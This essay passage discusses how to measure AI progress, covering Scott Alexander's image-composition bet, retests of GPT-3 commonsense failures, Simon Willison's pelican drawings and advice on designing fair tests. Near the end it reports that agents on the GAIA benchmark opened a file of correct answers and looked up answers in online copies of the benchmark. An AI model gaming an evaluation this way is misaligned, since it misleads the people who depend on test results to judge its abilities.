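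Reliability may be improving fast even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that if the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90 to 99 percent will be about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9. Nobody yet has the data to show which projection is right.

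### A three-year bet on five prompts

The five prompts Alexander gave to Parti came from a bet. In June 2022, OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and some lipstick, but was likely to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt said the fox was wearing it. Alexander predicted that ordinary progress would soon fix such mistakes. A commenter called Vitor objected in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that the mistakes came from the lack of "an actual internal world model". The two bet $100 on the outcome.

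Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet. On June 1, 2025, Alexander would choose the best image model available and have it make ten pictures for each of five prompts. One prompt asked for a library scene in the style of stained glass, showing a woman and, perched on her shoulder, a raven that holds a key in its beak. Another asked for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Gwern would settle any disagreement.

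Alexander announced victory after three months. He judged that Google's Imagen had got three prompts right, with robots in place of people because Imagen did not draw people. Readers protested, and Edwin Chen of the data company Surge had professional evaluators look at the same pictures. They accepted only one, and Alexander agreed to wait.

| Date | Model | Judge | Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
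| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge's evaluators | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | A reader | 4 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern | 5 of 5 |

*DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) reports the January 2024 result and includes the pictures. The result surprised many people. Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of success within the year at 90 percent (*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality*, 2022). They may have expected faster progress or a more lenient judge.

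The bet is far better evidence of a trend than seven unrelated pictures would be, because it fixed the prompts, the number of attempts, the passing score and the date in advance. The date mattered because several people tried the prompts on new models during the three years. If the first claim of success had counted, Alexander would have won in September 2022 with pictures that independent judges rejected.

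But the terms measured capability, not reliability. A model that gets only one picture in ten right, whatever the prompt, has a 65 percent chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten tries, so it would have had a 77 percent chance of passing at least three of the five prompts and winning the bet. GPT-4o did much better. Alexander reports that it got all of its pictures on the first try.

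The judging was also inconsistent. In 2022, Surge's evaluators complained that the ball in "a red basketball" was more orange than red. In 2025, Gwern was willing to call a similar ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. For Imagen 3, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* counted four successes from only four pictures per prompt, while Alexander counted three. These differences don't affect who won in 2025, since GPT-4o would have passed with two prompts to spare, but they make the scores from the years between hard to compare.

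The two sides still disagree about what the result means. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet but disputes the suggestion that AI has mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. Success on the five prompts can't settle that question, because they had been public for three years, so a developer could have trained on them, and each asks for only a few details. Alexander himself reported that GPT-4o failed a harder prompt, for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key. He expected later systems to solve this by drawing a picture in stages and checking it against the prompt.

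### Retesting old failures

Another way to compare generations is to rerun published failures on newer models. In 2020 Davis and Marcus ran 157 tests of common sense on GPT-3, using about 80 prompts. Two years later, Alexander took six prompts that GPT-3 had failed and tried them on a newer version. It got four right and one wrong, and one answer was questionable.

Retesting only the questions a model got wrong can show improvement but not decline, so a rise from none right to four out of six can overstate the model's progress. Suppose a model answers each question correctly half the time, by chance. If someone collects six questions it got wrong and asks them again, with no change to the model, it will get about three right on average, and there is a 34 percent chance that it will get four or more. Retesting only the questions it got right would be just as misleading in the other direction.

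Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, made this objection and ran the whole list again.

| | Tests | Success | Flawed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Some of GPT-3's answers got worse between 2020 and 2022. When asked how many frogs are on a log if there were six, two leave and three join, it gave the correct answer of seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

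The full list gives a fairer comparison than Alexander's six prompts, but with samples this small, the margin of error on the five-point gain is about 13 points either way, so the results are compatible with no improvement or a substantial one. Davis and Marcus also ran each prompt only once in 2022. When they asked about pouring a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, they got an answer they marked as flawed, while Alexander had got a clearly correct one. They also graded the answers themselves, by a strict standard that didn't capture some changes they noticed in the new version, which gave far fewer ridiculous answers and made subtler errors. They published all 80 answers with their grades, so readers who disagree can grade them again.

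As with the six prompts, newer models did better on the kinds of problems in later lists. In January 2020 Marcus published easy problems that GPT-2 couldn't solve, and concluded that it was time to consider "investing in different approaches." GPT-3 could solve most of them, according to *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, and Marcus then published 15 problems that GPT-3 got wrong. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 solved 15 such problems.

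Luck can't explain that last result, because an unchanged model that was right half the time would get 15 old failures right in a row only once in about 33,000 tries. GPT-4 was better on these problems, which counts against the view that solving them required a different kind of system. But the problems had been public and may have been in its training data, so success on them doesn't show how well it would do on new ones. The next list of failures doesn't show that nothing has changed, either, since a determined critic could compile one for every generation in the table at the start of this section.

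### One prompt for every new model

Simon Willison has run a simpler series since 2024. When a new model comes out, he asks it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, a picture written as code. The early drawings were mostly jumbled shapes, and the better recent ones are clearly pelicans on bicycles. Because he uses the same prompt and posts both good and bad drawings, the series shows a trend that a collection of each model's best work would not.

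Willison's pelican test is also a joke, as he admits, and a weak measurement. He usually shows one drawing per model, so a lucky result can make one model look better than another, and he judges the drawings by eye. The prompt is now so famous that a company could train for it, or a model could learn from the many pelican drawings already online. Willison says he would ask for other animals on other vehicles to catch a company that had trained for the prompt. If a new model drew the pelican much better than an otter on a scooter, the improvement would probably be narrow.

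### Turning an example into a test

A tester can turn one striking failure, such as Alexander's lipstick-wearing fox, into a test of progress. The tester lists animals, clothes, objects and positions, and has a program combine them at random into 200 prompts. This separates general improvement from training on one famous picture. The prompts should range from two requirements to eight. If a model meets each requirement 90 percent of the time, independently, it will get every detail right in 73 percent of pictures with three requirements but only 53 percent of those with six. At 98 percent per requirement, the figures are 94 and 89 percent. The harder prompts can therefore still show progress after models have nearly mastered the easy ones.

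The tester should also write down the criteria for success before seeing any pictures, including whether an orange ball counts as red. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan chose their measures before running their experiments, so that the results couldn't influence the choice. Publishing the rules also lets outsiders catch mistakes, such as the one they found in the consistency formula. Judges shouldn't know which model made each picture, because Alexander and at least one other interested party saw more success than others did.

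Each prompt needs several attempts, and all of them should count. Five pictures per prompt would show whether a model can ever draw the scene and whether it can do so every time. But more attempts at the same prompts can't replace more prompts, because failures cluster. Rewording some prompts would show whether success depends on a particular phrase, as it did for many of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested.

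The number of prompts determines how small a change the test can detect. Fifty fresh questions are enough to distinguish a failure rate of 20 percent from one of 2 percent, since they should produce about ten failures at the higher rate and one at the lower. They are too few to distinguish 2 percent from 0.2 percent, because the chance of seeing no failures in fifty questions is 36 percent at the higher rate and 90 percent at the lower. If anyone had counted the failures among the 5,000 questions that the public asked at the start of this section, that would have been enough to distinguish these two rates, with about 100 failures expected at 2 percent and 10 at 0.2 percent.

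When the next model arrives, the tester gives it the same prompts under the same conditions and has the same judges grade both sets of pictures together. Saving the old pictures is wise because companies retire old models, and so is keeping half of the prompts secret. Researchers at Princeton University found that agents taking the GAIA benchmark could open a file containing the right answers, and that many looked the answers up in online copies of the benchmark. The researchers closed these routes before publishing their final results. Testing with a fresh set of prompts from the same program is a further check, because a model that has merely learned the old set will do worse on the new one.

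Finally, the tester should publish every result, including the dull ones. The report can still open with a single picture of a fox, as long as readers can see how often the model drew the fox correctly.

### Two measures from 2026

Some organizations already run tests of this kind. Princeton University's tracker added several models released in 2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Reliability rose slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. These results cover only the first half of the year, and newer models have appeared since.

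OpenAI estimates that its own agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, but that their failure rate fell by less than a third, from 77 to 54 percent.

Both measures are better evidence of a trend than any number of screenshots, because they compare results on defined kinds of work at different dates. But two benchmarks can't cover everything people do with agents. OpenAI's tasks come from its own research, and neither measure provides much evidence about open-ended work whose quality is hard to grade.
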